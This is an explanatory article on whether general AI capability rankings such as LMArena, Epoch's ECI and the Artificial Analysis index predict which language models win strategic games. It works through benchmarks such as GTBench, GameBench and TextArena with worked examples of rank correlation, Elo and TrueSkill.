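# Do general capability rankings predict which AI agent wins strategic interactions?

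## What general rankings measure and what it means to win a game

A large language model is a program that learns from text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. New versions appear every few weeks, and buyers, journalists and researchers compare them using general capability rankings, which order models by overall ability. Some rankings combine results from many tests. Others use votes from people who pick the better of two models' answers.

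Neither method gives the model an opponent. When a model plays poker, haggles over a price or hides its role in a party game, its success depends on what the other side does. Game theory calls such situations strategic. Since 2024, researchers have set language models against each other in many games, from chess to bargaining, so one can check whether the higher-ranked model tends to win. One would expect so, because following rules, keeping track of a position and calculating ahead help with both exam questions and chess. But rankings may not predict the winner when a game requires skills that exam questions rarely call for, such as guessing what an opponent holds or changing plan when a partner does.

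### Indices built from benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The simplest kind of index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. It has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One evaluation grades changes to open-source software on whether a maintainer would accept them. Another has 1,000 questions from a very hard exam.

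None of the nine evaluations is a game. AA-Briefcase, which carries 15% of the weight, comes closest to a contest. Models prepare business documents, a judge model compares two submissions for analysis and presentation, and Artificial Analysis combines these verdicts with a checklist score to produce ratings. But neither model can respond to the other's submission. Artificial Analysis sets the weights by judgment and changes them between versions. In the September version, it gave 30% to agent tasks, 30% to general tasks, and 20% each to coding and scientific reasoning.

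Epoch AI, a research organisation, built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a harder problem. Models of different years have sat different tests, so their averages do not compare. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who took different papers. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on a single scale. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

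$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which tells how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Take two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same rise lifts it only from 39% to 59%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

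Every other score has a margin of error. In an Epoch AI table of leading models, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so a model that leads by two or three points is probably ahead, but not certainly.

Epoch AI builds the ECI only from benchmarks that yield a score between 0 and 1, so it excludes those that report ratings from head-to-head comparisons, which matter for games. A highly specialised model can also get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field, so a small model trained for a single game could score low and still win that game.

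A single score also hides how a model's ability varies across fields. When Lee broke ECI scores down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Astra scored 170 in mathematics. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, replaces the single scale with four skill axes, in part because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so benchmarks can't be put in a single order of difficulty.

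### Votes and the Elo formula

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now simply Arena, asks the public. A visitor types a request, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model, as Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Project MPG*, point out. This statistical method gives each model one number and chooses the numbers so that the differences between them match the observed votes as closely as possible. On the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, the predicted chance that A comes out ahead of B is

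$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

*p* depends only on the difference between the ratings. For a gap of 90 points, the exponent is −90/400 = −0.225, ten to that power is about 0.596, and *p* is 1/1.596, or about 63%. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) gives the example of a version of GPT-4 that stood 90 points above GPT-3.5 on LMArena, so people preferred its answers about 63% of the time. A gap of 400 points would give 91%.

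On LMArena, that 63% is the chance that a voter prefers GPT-4's answer. It doesn't estimate how often GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5 at chess or poker, which could be 50% or 95%. The formula predicts game results only when the ratings come from games. Votes are also purely relative, so a contest between two bad answers can look the same in the ranking as one between two good answers, a criticism that Spangher and colleagues repeat. And the model that voters prefer is not necessarily better at a particular ability. Nguyen and colleagues scored models on common sense, by how often they agreed with the human majority and how well they predicted it, and the two GPT models scored almost the same, 78.4% and 76.8%.

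Researchers who rate actual game play use the same family of methods. Elo's original procedure adjusts two players' ratings after each game, in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all results at once. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online gaming, estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It also handles teams and games with more than two players.

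### Where the rankings disagree

General rankings disagree about which model is best. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra alone held first place on the ECI, but by 23 October it shared that place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis had Opus 5.5 ahead by 58 to 57. The difference was small, and new models soon overtook both models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 59 on the Artificial Analysis index (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026), and then Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By then, the top two on the ECI were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

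LMArena's voters produced quite another order. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), published the standings for 23 to 29 November. Here are six of the top ten, with their scores on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | LMArena rating (place) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1502 (8th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 1527 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1507 (5th) |
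| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 1520 (2nd) |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 50 | 1512 (4th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 1502 (9th) |

The leader on the Artificial Analysis index was level in LMArena's main ranking with Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model that scored 1503. No OpenAI model made the top ten. IT之家 notes that the votes reflect preference rather than tested ability, and that differences within the margin of error count as ties. The ranking also depends on the task, as Fable 5.2 came first in LMArena's separate ranking for web development.

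### Measuring how far two orderings agree

To compare a general ranking with the results of a game one needs a measure of agreement. The usual choice is a rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical). Spearman's rho starts from the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Five invented models show how it works:

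| Model | General rating | General rank | Game rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1490 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1480 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1350 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1250 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs, *n*(*n*−1)/2. Five models make ten pairs, and only A–C and B–C switch, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The two measures usually have the same sign, but tau tends to be smaller, so a tau from one study should not be compared directly with a rho from another.

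Now drop D and E and keep the top three. Their ranks in the game are still 2, 3 and 1, but rho falls to 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Nothing about the models has changed. Seven of the ten pairs involved D or E, and those were the easy ones, in which a strong model met a much weaker one. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. If the relation between ratings and results is a straight line with even scatter, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation *r* over the whole field shrinks to

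$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

in a group whose ratings spread only *u* times as widely. A correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.55 when the spread halves, and 0.32 when it falls to a quarter.

Frontier models score within a narrow range on general rankings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the best models of four companies within 25 LMArena points of each other in March 2026, from Anthropic's at 1,503 to OpenAI's at 1,481. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. In the November standings, the top ten models are within 26 points of each other. A poor match between rankings and game results among such models is weak evidence against the rankings, because the rankings barely separate them.

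The same caution applies to the six real models above. Rho between the Artificial Analysis index and LMArena is only about 0.1 when tied models share the average of their places. Tests and votes can agree much more closely over a wider field. Spangher and colleagues built an index from a handful of benchmarks for about a dozen models of 2024, some of them small and open, and found a correlation of 0.92 between its scores and LMArena's ratings. The correlation between ranks was 0.69. Ranks leave out the size of the gaps between models, so swaps among closely matched models lower a rank correlation more than a score correlation.

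Correlations based on few models are also imprecise. Ordering the five invented models at random would give a rho of 0.7 or more 12% of the time (14 of 120 possible orders). With ten models, an observed Pearson correlation of 0.6 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with both no relation and a very strong one. With forty models, the interval would narrow to between 0.35 and 0.77. Nguyen and colleagues compared common sense with LMArena ratings across 24 models and found a correlation of 0.22, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.57. Many game experiments include fewer than 24 models.

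### Four ways in which games differ

Strategic interactions include both chess and games in which two partners try to identify the same picture. Most can be classified by four features: whether information is hidden, whether chance plays a role, how far the players' interests align, and whether the players can talk to each other.

| Game | Hidden information | Chance | Interests | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
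| Chess | none | none | opposed | no |
| Backgammon | none | dice | opposed | no |
| Poker | private cards | the deal | opposed | bets only |
| Werewolf | secret roles | the deal of roles | opposed teams | yes |
| Haggling over a price | each side's limit | usually none | mixed | yes |
| Describing a picture to a partner | what the partner sees | usually none | shared | yes |

In a game of perfect information, every player sees the whole state of play, so a player who could calculate far enough ahead would need no other skill. When information is imperfect, part of the state is hidden, such as opponents' cards in poker. Players must infer what others hold from how they act, and avoid revealing too much through their own moves. Werewolf, a party game in which a secret minority eliminates the other players while everyone debates whom to expel, consists almost entirely of such inference and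 concealment.

A game can involve chance without hidden information, as backgammon does with its dice. Dice and shuffled cards let the weaker player win more often, so the same difference in skill produces a smaller difference in results and takes more games to detect.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so it is clear who won. In a cooperative game, the partners succeed or fail together, and a strong model with a weak partner may do badly. Mixed-motive games lie between the two. Suppose a seller will accept anything above 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100. Any price in that range leaves both better off, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. A seller who insists on 99 and gets no deal earns nothing, despite making no concessions. Whether that seller did better than one who settled for 75 depends on whether we measure profit, share of the gain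 or number of deals.

Games in which players talk involve persuasion, lying and detecting lies. They are also more like the chats that LMArena's visitors judge, so those visitors' votes might predict winners better in these games than in chess. This is a conjecture, and one can argue the opposite, since an answer that pleases a reader may reveal too much to an opponent.

### Equilibrium and cyclic results

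The phrase "the best player" can be ambiguous, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and both players choose at the same time. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely. Every move earns zero on average against an opponent who plays this way, so neither player gains by switching.

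Equilibrium play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but in rock-paper-scissors it does not punish mistakes. Suppose a model plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round. An equilibrium player gains nothing on average against the same model. A model that cannot lose in the long run may therefore finish a tournament behind a riskier one that exploits its opponents' habits.

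Fixed habits also produce cyclic results. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each always beats one rival and always loses to the other. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating and so predicts a 50% win rate for every match, though the true rates are 0% and 100%. No single list of ratings can predict all three results correctly, because any list that puts paper above rock and scissors above paper must also put scissors above rock. The standings then depend on who enters. Paper wins six of its seven matches and comes first in a field of six rock players, one paper and one scissors, but it would come last in a field of six scissors players, one paper and one rock.

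Language models are less rigid than these programs, and any cycles among them will be partial. But every general ranking is a single list, so strong cycles in a game limit how well any general ranking can predict its matches.

### The harness, the forfeit and the margin of victory

A language model produces text, and other software, called the harness, turns that text into moves. The harness includes the prompts that explain the rules and the position, the checks on whether a move is legal, the number of retries, and any memory of earlier rounds the model gets. When a model names an illegal move or gives an answer the software cannot read, the harness may record a forfeit, which counts as a loss even if the model's strategy was no worse. Suppose a model forfeits 20 games out of 100 and wins 60% of the rest. It ends with 48 wins and looks like the weaker player, although it won most of the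 games it completed. Forfeits matter to someone who wants to deploy the model as it is, but they mislead someone who wants to know how well it reasons about opponents.

A model's rank also depends on its settings. IT之家 reports that LMArena's ranking for agent tasks places Claude Opus 5.5 second at its "Max" setting, with 19.1%, and eighth at "High", with 13.9%. A general score for one setting may be of little use in predicting the result of a match played at another.

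Suppose a general ranking places three models in the order P, Q, R, and they play each other many times. P beats R in 90% of their games but Q in only 45%, and Q beats R in 60%. Averaged over both opponents, P wins 67.5% of its games, Q 57.5% and R 25%, so the general ranking predicts the order of the final table perfectly. But it wrongly predicts that P will beat Q. A high rank correlation can therefore show that stronger models win more on average without showing which model wins a particular matchup.

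A third question is how large the advantage is. A ranking can put every pair of models in the right order even if the higher-ranked model wins only 51% of the time, which would be little help in choosing an agent for a single negotiation. In poker, a player can win most hands and still lose overall by winning small pots and losing large ones. Small advantages are also hard to establish. After 100 games without draws, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes nearly 400 games.

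## GTBench: ten classic games and the models of 2024

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had language models play ten familiar games against simple programs and against one another. The models are long out of date, but the games cover most of the classification above, and LMArena's visitors had voted on most of the same models. We can therefore check, for each game, whether the models people preferred also won.

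### The ten games

| Game | Hidden information | Chance | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | none | none | opposed |
| Connect-4 | none | none | opposed |
| Breakthrough | none | none | opposed |
| Nim | none | none | opposed |
| Pig | none | dice | opposed |
| Kuhn poker | one card each | the deal | opposed |
| Liar's Dice | one die each | the roll | opposed |
| Blind auction | the rival's valuation and bid | the valuations | mixed |
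| Negotiation | what the other side values | the values | mixed |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | only the rival's current choice | none | mixed |

In Breakthrough, each side advances its pieces across a board, here three columns by eight rows, and the first to reach the far row wins. In Nim, players take matches from any one of four piles, and whoever takes the last match loses. Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck. In Liar's Dice, each player sees one die and makes rising claims about both dice until one player calls the other a liar. In Pig, players roll a die as many times as they like each turn, but lose the turn's points if they roll a 1.

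In the blind auction, bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. In the negotiation, two sides divide peppers, strawberries and cherries, which they value differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose to stay silent or testify. Testifying always shortens a suspect's own sentence, but they serve two years each if both testify and only one year each if both stay silent.

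The harness gave each model the rules and the state of the game and asked for one legal move. If a model made an illegal move, Duan and colleagues discarded the match, and they kept going until each pairing had 50 valid matches, with each side starting 25. The results therefore contain no forfeits, and they can flatter a model that often breaks the rules. With one kind of prompt, Meta's CodeLlama-34B completed only 58% of its Breakthrough matches, so it needed about 86 attempts to reach 50. (The number in such a name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.)

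### How GTBench scores a match-up

The main score is the normalized relative advantage (NRA). If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the total scores of two players over all their matches, then

$$\text{NRA}_A=\frac{S_A-S_B}{S_A+S_B}$$

In zero-sum games, a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A model with 30 wins, 10 draws and 10 losses has 35 points to its opponent's 15, so its NRA is (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4. NRA runs from −1, when a model loses every match, to +1, when it wins every match. GPT-4's average NRA against GPT-3.5 was 0.13, which in a zero-sum game would mean 56.5% of the points. A player that strong would still lose more matches than it won in about one in seven 50-match sets.

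In the other games, NRA uses the players' rewards instead of wins, and it doesn't reflect how much there was to share. A negotiator who gets 6 to the opponent's 4 has an NRA of 0.2, and so does one who gets 3 to the opponent's 2.

### Against a search program

In most games, the models first faced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a standard method that predates language models. Here, the program plays out 1,000 continuations from the current position, using partly random moves. It tries the moves that have done well so far more often, then chooses the most promising one.

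In the four games without chance or hidden information, every model scored −1 against MCTS, whichever prompt it used. The models almost never drew, even at tic-tac-toe. All of them did well against an opponent that moved at random. GPT-4 did best, and Meta's Llama-3-70B led the open-weight models.

General ability may still help at board games even when every model loses every match to the program. The models then all tie, so one can't compute a rank correlation between their results and any other ranking. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Suppose model A would beat the program in 2% of matches and model B in 0.1%. A would still lose all 50 matches 36% of the time, and B 95% of the time, so both could easily score −1. Yet by the Elo formula, A would beat B in about 95% of their matches. The models in GTBench did differ in strength when they played each other. At Breakthrough, Llama-3-70B's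 Elo rating was 349 points above that of the older Llama-2-70B, which implies an 88% win rate.

In games with chance or hidden information, most scores against the programs were close to zero, and GPT-4 outscored them at Kuhn poker. At Liar's Dice, however, the models again scored near −1. Duan and colleagues conclude that language models are competitive in such games, but some of this apparent equality comes from the games and the scoring.

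In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent was tit-for-tat rather than MCTS. Tit-for-tat stays silent in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It never finishes ahead of the other player or more than one betrayal behind, so over many rounds strong and weak players will both have an NRA close to zero.

Kuhn poker has a different problem, because the scoring rule counts hands won and ignores the chips. A player who always bets wins whenever the opponent passes and otherwise wins with the higher card, so they win at least half of all hands on average without any skill. Luck also matters a great deal over 50 hands. Without draws, the 95% margin of error on a single NRA is about ±0.28.

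*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) removes part of the luck from its poker results and reports a very different result for GPT-4, which lost 136 ± 26 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a forced bet, used here as the unit.) Folding every hand would have lost only 65. GPT-5.3 lost 16, so the models differed greatly in ability, and a better test could detect it.

### Model against model

For the contests between models, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt was the common opponent. These are the average NRAs against it:

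| Model | Deterministic games | Other games | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama-34B | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.14 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek-7B | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.20 |

If every game were either won or lost, the average over 500 matches would have a margin of error of about 0.09. So GPT-4 was probably better than GPT-3.5, and Llama-2-70B was clearly worse. The models in between are hard to tell apart from GPT-3.5 or from each other.

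Duan and colleagues found that most open models were weaker than commercial ones in complex games, with Llama-3-70B as the exception. This result depends heavily on Breakthrough, which has the most positions and moves of the deterministic games. Without this one game of the ten, CodeLlama rises from −0.01 to 0.08 and overtakes Llama-3-70B, which falls from 0.04 to −0.01, while GPT-4 falls only to 0.11.

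The paper also argues that training on program code improves strategic play. CodeLlama beat the much larger Llama-2-70B by a wide margin, though the two differ in more than their training on code. The DeepSeek results support the claim less well. The small coding model led DeepSeek-67B by only 0.02 and did much worse in the deterministic games, where one would expect practice with code to help most.

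A few pairings also suggest that results depend on the specific matchup. Llama-2-70B scored −0.20 against GPT-3.5 but −0.10 against GPT-4, the stronger model, and CodeLlama scored −0.01 against both. A single rating per model would predict that both do worse against GPT-4, but the discrepancies are small enough to be luck.

### Prompts and settings

Duan and colleagues also tried prompts meant to make models reason more. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it moves. With tree-of-thought prompting, it produces several lines of reasoning and votes on them. Against the random player, these methods clearly helped only one model, a small one from the French company Mistral.

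Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama-3-70B's score against GPT-3.5 from 0.04 to 0.07 and left GPT-4's at 0.13, but it lowered CodeLlama's from −0.01 to −0.09. Llama-2-70B's score against GPT-4 fell from −0.10 to −0.23. Duan and colleagues suggest that strong models can use the extra reasoning, while weaker ones make more mistakes as they reason. They checked 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand and found that its most common error was to make a sensible plan and then choose a move that did not carry it out.

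Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, mattered even more. GPT-3.5 at temperature 0.8 scored −0.34 in deterministic games against itself at 0.2. That deficit is larger than GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, and no general ranking could have predicted it, since both players were the same model.

### The voters' order and the winners' order

GTBench also gives Elo ratings for six models in five of the games. Comparing these with LMArena's ratings requires combining several snapshots. *Arena Learning* (2024) reproduces LMArena's English-language ratings for four of the six models. A compilation called *score 240517* includes the version of GPT-4 that GTBench tested, and LMArena's older *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023) includes CodeLlama. The table below shows LMArena's ratings and each model's place in the games.

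| Model | LMArena | Tic-tac-toe | Breakthrough | Auction | Kuhn poker | Liar's Dice | Average Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1227 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 1165 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1097 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1052 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1028 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 1009 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
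| **Rho with LMArena** | | −0.37 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The overall agreement is fairly good, but it is based on only six models. A random order would reach a rho of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time. CodeLlama and Mistral-7B are also so close on LMArena that their order could be wrong, and swapping them would lower the overall rho to 0.66.

The models' order at Liar's Dice matches the voters' general ranking exactly, while their order at tic-tac-toe is closer to the reverse. Liar's Dice also separated the models most, with 385 Elo points between first and last, followed by Breakthrough with 349. In the other three games the spread was only 211 to 220 points. Since GTBench updates ratings by up to 20 points after each match, luck alone can move a rating by about 40. The general ranking therefore matched the results best in the two games where differences in skill showed most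 clearly, and some of the disagreement elsewhere is probably noise.

I doubt that noise explains all of the tic-tac-toe results, though. Llama-3-70B, which LMArena voters rated highest of these six models, finished last, 218 points behind CodeLlama. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that its performance on LMArena was also uneven, very good on some types of request and very poor on others.

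The averages differ from the Arena ranking mainly on Llama-2-70B, which voters preferred to GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama although it played worse than both. GPT-3.5's rating may be too low, because Arena reported a "strange performance drop" for this version after its predecessor had been rated 1112.

The site's *leaderboard table 20230802* (2023) lists scores on the exam benchmark MMLU of 70% for an earlier version of GPT-3.5 and 63% for Llama-2-70B, the same order as in GTBench. But CodeLlama scored only 54% on MMLU and still played better than Llama-2-70B. Ranking the models by MMLU would therefore have avoided the voters' mistake about GPT-3.5 but not the one about CodeLlama.

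### GameBench

Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GameBench*, chose nine lesser-known games, for which models were less likely to have read strategy guides. With plain prompts, a newer GPT-4 rated above GPT-3.5 in only two of them, Codenames and Two Rooms and a Boom, both of which depend on talking to other players. Overall it rated below a player that moved at random, though on LMArena it was 180 points above GPT-3.5. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 was ahead in five games and tied in one. *GameBench* attributes the poor overall result mainly to Sea Battle, but its table gives GPT-4 far lower ratings in Air, Land, Sea (−7.38) and Pit (−4.42). GPT-4's average score in Air, Land, Sea was zero, and a Bradley-Terry fit can't give a finite rating to a player who loses every match without further assumptions, so −7.38 is another floor effect and doesn't measure how badly GPT-4 played. Costarelli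 and colleagues also doubt that one rating can summarise such different games.

### What later models changed

The mixed results of chain-of-thought prompting date from before companies trained models to reason at length on their own. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) found that three such models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, outperformed the others in a set of short games, though none of the three dominated. Counting ties, o3-mini came first in seven games, R1 in five and o1 in four.

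*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of GTBench. Rada and Lisý built on GTBench's software and tested nine newer models at tic-tac-toe and Nim, again against MCTS with 1,000 simulations. At tic-tac-toe, where perfect play leads to a draw, the three strongest models each drew 96 to 100 of their 100 games. At Nim, all nine won more often than they lost.

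Rada and Lisý sorted the models into three tiers according to public benchmarks, which makes the Nim results a small test of general rankings. Here are the wins in 100 games:

| Tier | OpenAI | Google | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | GPT-5 nano: 72 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: 95 | GPT-OSS 120B: 84 |
| Intermediate | GPT-5 mini: 68 | Gemini 3 Flash: 98 | Qwen 3.5 122B: 81 |
| Frontier | GPT-5.4: 86 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 100 | GLM-5.2: 94 |

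The frontier model did best within each column, but the tiers predict much less across columns, where Google's cheapest model won more games than GPT-5.4. In Nim, the second player can always force a win from the starting position, so a model facing a perfect player can win at most 50 of 100 games with alternating starts. Six of the nine models won exactly 50, so their scores hide any differences between them, as ties at the bottom did in 2024.

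Familiarity with these old games could also inflate the models' results. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a game with the same structure, in which players try to collect three numbers with a given sum. Most models played about as well as before, even when their reasoning rarely mentioned tic-tac-toe, so memory is probably not the main explanation for their results.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 still lost all ten of their Connect-4 games to MCTS, though it ran 5,000 simulations per move instead of GTBench's 1,000. The models differed in how long they lasted, with Gemini averaging 13.9 moves and GLM only 6.2. With perfect play on both sides, each player would make at least 20.

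*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) is a much larger comparison, giving 39 models a separate Elo rating for each game. In two of its rating tables, the top five OpenAI models are the same, in the same order, from GPT-6 Astra down to GPT-5.2. Lower down, the order depends on the game. GPT-5 mini is 121 points behind GPT-6 Luna in one table and 126 points ahead in the other.

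## TextArena and MindGames: small trained agents against large general ones

GTBench and GameBench mostly tested models as companies had released them and varied the prompts. But someone who needs an agent for a particular game can also train a small model on it or build extra software around a large one. TextArena, a website for text games between language models, lets people enter such agents. In 2025, the MindGames competition used TextArena's software to set these agents against general models, and a small model trained on the games finished just ahead of GPT-5.

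### Seventy-four games and a matchmaker

According to IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?*, researchers at IBM and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, developed TextArena. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection that began with 57 games and had grown to 74 by publication, though some were still unfinished. Sixteen are for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. The collection includes Breakthrough, Nim and Kuhn poker from GTBench and Codenames from GameBench, along with chess, debate and the alliance game Diplomacy.

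The agent reads a description of the position and answers in words. Online, an agent signs up for one or more games, and the site matches it with another model or a person. All human players share a single entry called "Humanity", so a model that ranks above it has outperformed a mixture of novices and experts. By the time of the paper, the site had rated 283 models, 64 of which it hosted itself.

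Guertler and colleagues argue that exam benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, whereas a contest can rank players as long as they differ in ability. They also want to avoid human judges, who may struggle to assess answers from a model that knows more than they do. Both are good reasons to use games, but some games also have a ceiling. The strongest models in Rada and Lisý's experiment had nearly reached it at tic-tac-toe.

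### How TrueSkill updates a rating

TrueSkill describes a player's skill as a bell curve. Its mean μ is the best estimate, and its standard deviation σ is the uncertainty. TextArena starts every newcomer at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.3), so their skill is probably between 8 and 42.

Nobody plays equally well every time, so TrueSkill adds random variation to each performance, with a standard deviation β that is usually 25/6, or about 4.2. The better performance on the day wins. Before a match without draws, the predicted chance that A beats B is

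$$P(A\text{ wins})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{c}\right),\qquad c=\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability (Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%). A lead of 4.2 points between two players with well-established ratings gives the leader a 76% chance. If the ratings are uncertain, *c* is larger and the prediction moves towards 50%.

Suppose A wins. With *t* = (μ_A − μ_B)/*c*, the new estimates are

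$$\mu_A\leftarrow\mu_A+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v(t),\qquad \mu_B\leftarrow\mu_B-\frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v(t),\qquad v(t)=\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The factor *v* measures surprise. It is close to zero when a strong favourite wins and large when an outsider does. The winner's uncertainty also shrinks:

$$\sigma_A^2\leftarrow\sigma_A^2\left[1-\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c^2}\,v(t)\bigl(v(t)+t\bigr)\right]$$

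and the loser's shrinks in the same way.

When two newcomers meet, *c* is 13.2 and *v* is 0.80, so the winner rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser drops to 20.8, and both uncertainties (σ) fall from 8.3 to 7.2. If both players had long records and a σ of 1, the same result would move each rating by only 0.13. If a player rated 20 beat one rated 30, with the same σ of 1, each rating would move by 0.34, compared with 0.02 if the favourite won.

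TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. In a game with several players, it compares each player with those who finished next to them. A team win is weaker evidence of any one member's skill than a solo win, so ratings settle more slowly in team games.

TextArena keeps a separate TrueSkill rating for each game, as its *How We Calculate TrueSkill* explains. Like an Elo rating, it reflects only an agent's results against the opponents it met. TrueSkill corrects for those opponents' strength, but the correction is less reliable if the agent has met only a few.

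### Skill profiles and the ratings of 2025

The site also turns these ratings into a profile of ten "soft skills", such as bluffing, persuasion and planning. Its developers tagged each game with up to five skills and gave each tag a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games tagged with that skill. Suppose, using invented weights, that a model is rated 30 at Liar's Dice, where bluffing has a weight of 0.5, and 24 at a negotiation game, where bluffing has a weight of 0.25. Its bluffing score is (0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 24)/0.75 = 28.

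This makes the profiles easy to read, but they depend on the developers' opinion of what each game tests. A model that calculates odds well could win at Liar's Dice without bluffing, and its bluffing score would still rise. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* instead estimates skills from the results of about 38,000 TextArena matches in 30 games, in which 57 models played each other and sometimes people. One proposed use of the estimated skills is to predict how well models solve mathematical problems. If such predictions are accurate, ability at games overlaps with what exam benchmarks measure, at least across a wide range of models.

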